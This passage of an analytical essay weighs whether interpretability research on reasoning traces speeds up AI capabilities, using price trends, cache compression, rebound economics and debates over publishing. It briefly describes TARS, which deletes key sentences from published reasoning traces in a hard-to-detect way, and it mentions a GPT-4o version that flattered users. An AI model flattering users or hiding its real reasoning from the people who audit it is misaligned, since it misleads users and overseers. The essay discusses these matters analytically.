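Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for the most cost-effective models fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at open models, which should have smaller profit margins because many companies can offer them. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and model design.

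*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices. (This is not the Zhu of the Shadow Mask Distillation paper.) The November 2026 revision estimates that quality-adjusted list prices per token fell by about 40 percent per year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. The estimated yearly fall ranges from about 29 to 59 percent, depending on how Zhu treats errors in measuring capability and whether the capability scale includes six benchmarks that models may have seen in training.

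The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu's index tracks the price per token across the whole market, rather than the price per finished task. Zhu has too little data on finished tasks to show whether their price rose or fell. Those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, which is too few to test Epoch's result.

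To compare compression with these trends, a saving can be converted into the time the market would take to deliver the same reduction:

months = 12 × ln(saving) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

The table uses two savings from tests of cache compression. AbridgeKV finished problems 3.2 times as fast on a full machine. R-KV produced 6.6 times as many tokens per second with a tenth of the cache, but that figure doesn't account for any increase in output length.

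| Estimate of the price trend | Yearly fall | 3.2-fold saving (months) | 6.6-fold saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 5 | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fastest | 10-fold | 6 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slowest | 5-fold | 9 | 14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 13 | 21 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 27 | 44 |

By the task-based estimates, a good compression method saves about as much as 5 to 14 months of falling prices, which is substantial for one technique. But an operator gets the saving only once, and only on long outputs from busy machines, while the market trend has continued year after year. That trend may already include cache compression, so adding the two could count it twice.

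Zhu's results also suggest that lower serving costs may not lead to lower prices for customers. The prices of existing models barely moved, and all of the decline in quality-adjusted prices came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. A provider that halves its serving cost might keep the difference as profit or offer a larger, more capable model at the old price.

### Why cheaper use can raise spending

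Lower costs don't necessarily reduce the total amount spent on AI, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this a rebound. If the price falls by a factor of k, and use grows by k raised to the power ε, then:

total spending after ÷ total spending before = k^(ε − 1)

The exponent ε is the price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls to a quarter of its original level, an elasticity of 0.5 means that use doubles and spending halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows eightfold and spending doubles.

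Spending has grown. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because larger models and longer reasoning outweighed the savings per token. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't measure it. Models also improved, which attracted customers who would not have used the older ones at any price. Anthropic's spending also includes training. Estimating the elasticity would require a price change that left the model unchanged.

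The purpose of the extra use matters more than the total when classifying spillover. If compression lets a company serve ten times as many customers with the same model, it is cost-reducing even if the company's spending doubles. But revenue from the extra customers may also pay for training and so indirectly help advance the frontier, which a test of a compression method can't detect.

### Using thought anchors against copying

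The same research can also slow the spread of capabilities. Hartman and colleagues use thought anchors to defend against distillation, in which someone trains a model on the reasoning traces of a better one. Unauthorised distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities cheaply, often without the effects of its safety training.

Their method, TARS, edits each trace after the model has finished it. It scores the sentences with the model's receiver heads in a single pass, then deletes some of the highest-scoring ones, starting with plans, checks and expressions of uncertainty. These sentences guide the reasoning but contain few of the facts and calculations needed to follow the solution. TARS leaves the final answer unchanged, and the defender doesn't need to know which model the copier is training. The researchers report that TARS consistently made distillation less effective for two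 teacher models and several smaller students on mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks.

TARS draws much more on *Thought Anchors* than cache compression does. Its target, scores and order of deletion all come from that work, whereas ThinKV's number formats could have been chosen without it. TARS counteracts the access effect for closed models, while compression strengthens it for open ones.

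But TARS also has a downside for safety because it removes some of the sentences that best explain how the model reached its answer, in a way designed to be hard to detect. Outside researchers who study the published trace could draw the wrong conclusions about the model's reasoning. The developer could avoid this by keeping the original trace for its own monitoring and for auditors.

The hoped-for safety benefits of interpretability are harder to count. Bogdan and Macar suggested using thought anchors to debug and monitor models, but this is not yet a realised benefit. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. Its developer found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and, as far as is publicly known, did not use analysis of its internal workings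 to fix it.

### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share interpretability research. Researchers would publish work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and at first share riskier work only with a few trusted people. But they think better interpretability tools will probably help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help safety, so the field may have done little to advance capabilities so far only because its tools have been weak.

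They also collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed:

- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy. He thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without adding to understanding, but considered indirect effects too hard to predict.
- Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its results internally, kept them from the wider world and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.
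- Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all.

One commenter on the post quoted the writer 1a3orn, who would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for interpretability software that everyone used. This trade-off is unusually concrete because it includes a specific amount of acceleration that 1a3orn would accept for the benefit.

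None of these people was discussing the analysis of reasoning traces, but their arguments, applied to *Thought Anchors*, mostly favour publication. The paper's tests helped the designers of a compression method, but other researchers had already built eviction rules without those tests, and random eviction later matched several rules that rank tokens. Secrecy would also have hindered TARS and several studies of reasoning, which build on the published method.

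This case is weak evidence about the next one. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publishing decisions to account for most of the total effect, so a series of harmless minor papers doesn't show that a major one will be harmless. A finding that made training several times as efficient could outweigh all the others.

### A test for spillover

Classifying a new case requires knowing who gains, how much they gain, how much sooner they gain it, and whether withholding the analysis would have changed any of this. The table applies these questions to ThinKV's use of *Thought Anchors*, the clearest case of borrowing in cache compression.

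| Question | What to measure | ThinKV's use of *Thought Anchors* |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Whether the users are at the frontier or behind it | Mainly people who run open models with long traces |
| By how much? | Cost per correct answer with the analysis and with a simple substitute for it | Unknown, because nobody has tested ThinKV with shuffled labels |
| How much sooner? | The saving converted into months of falling prices | Two to three months, if the borrowed tests explained its whole 1.5-fold lead in throughput over R-KV |
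| Would withholding it have mattered? | Whether others had the same idea, or soon would have | Probably little for precision, perhaps more for the rule that shrinks segments at each transition |

The estimate of two to three months is generous, because ThinKV's speed comes largely from how it reuses memory. The estimate also depends on prices falling 5- to 13-fold per year.

For a leading laboratory, the growth of its own computing budget is a better measure of comparison than market prices. Suppose that rollouts take 70 percent of the time in a training run and compression makes them twice as fast without affecting their quality. The run then takes 65 percent of the original time, so the same machines can do 1.54 times as much training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold per year. A laboratory growing at that rate could afford the same increase without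 compression about four months later (12 × ln 1.54 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.7). The figure would be lower if training included long stages without rollouts, or if compression made the rollouts worse.

Whether a gain counts as spillover depends on what would have happened if the interpretability research had been withheld. If engineers would have found the same method at the same time anyway, the research contributed nothing to the gain, however large it was. If they would have found it six months later, the research is responsible only for those six months of use. Whether the gain is frontier-advancing then depends on what leading laboratories do with the method during that time.
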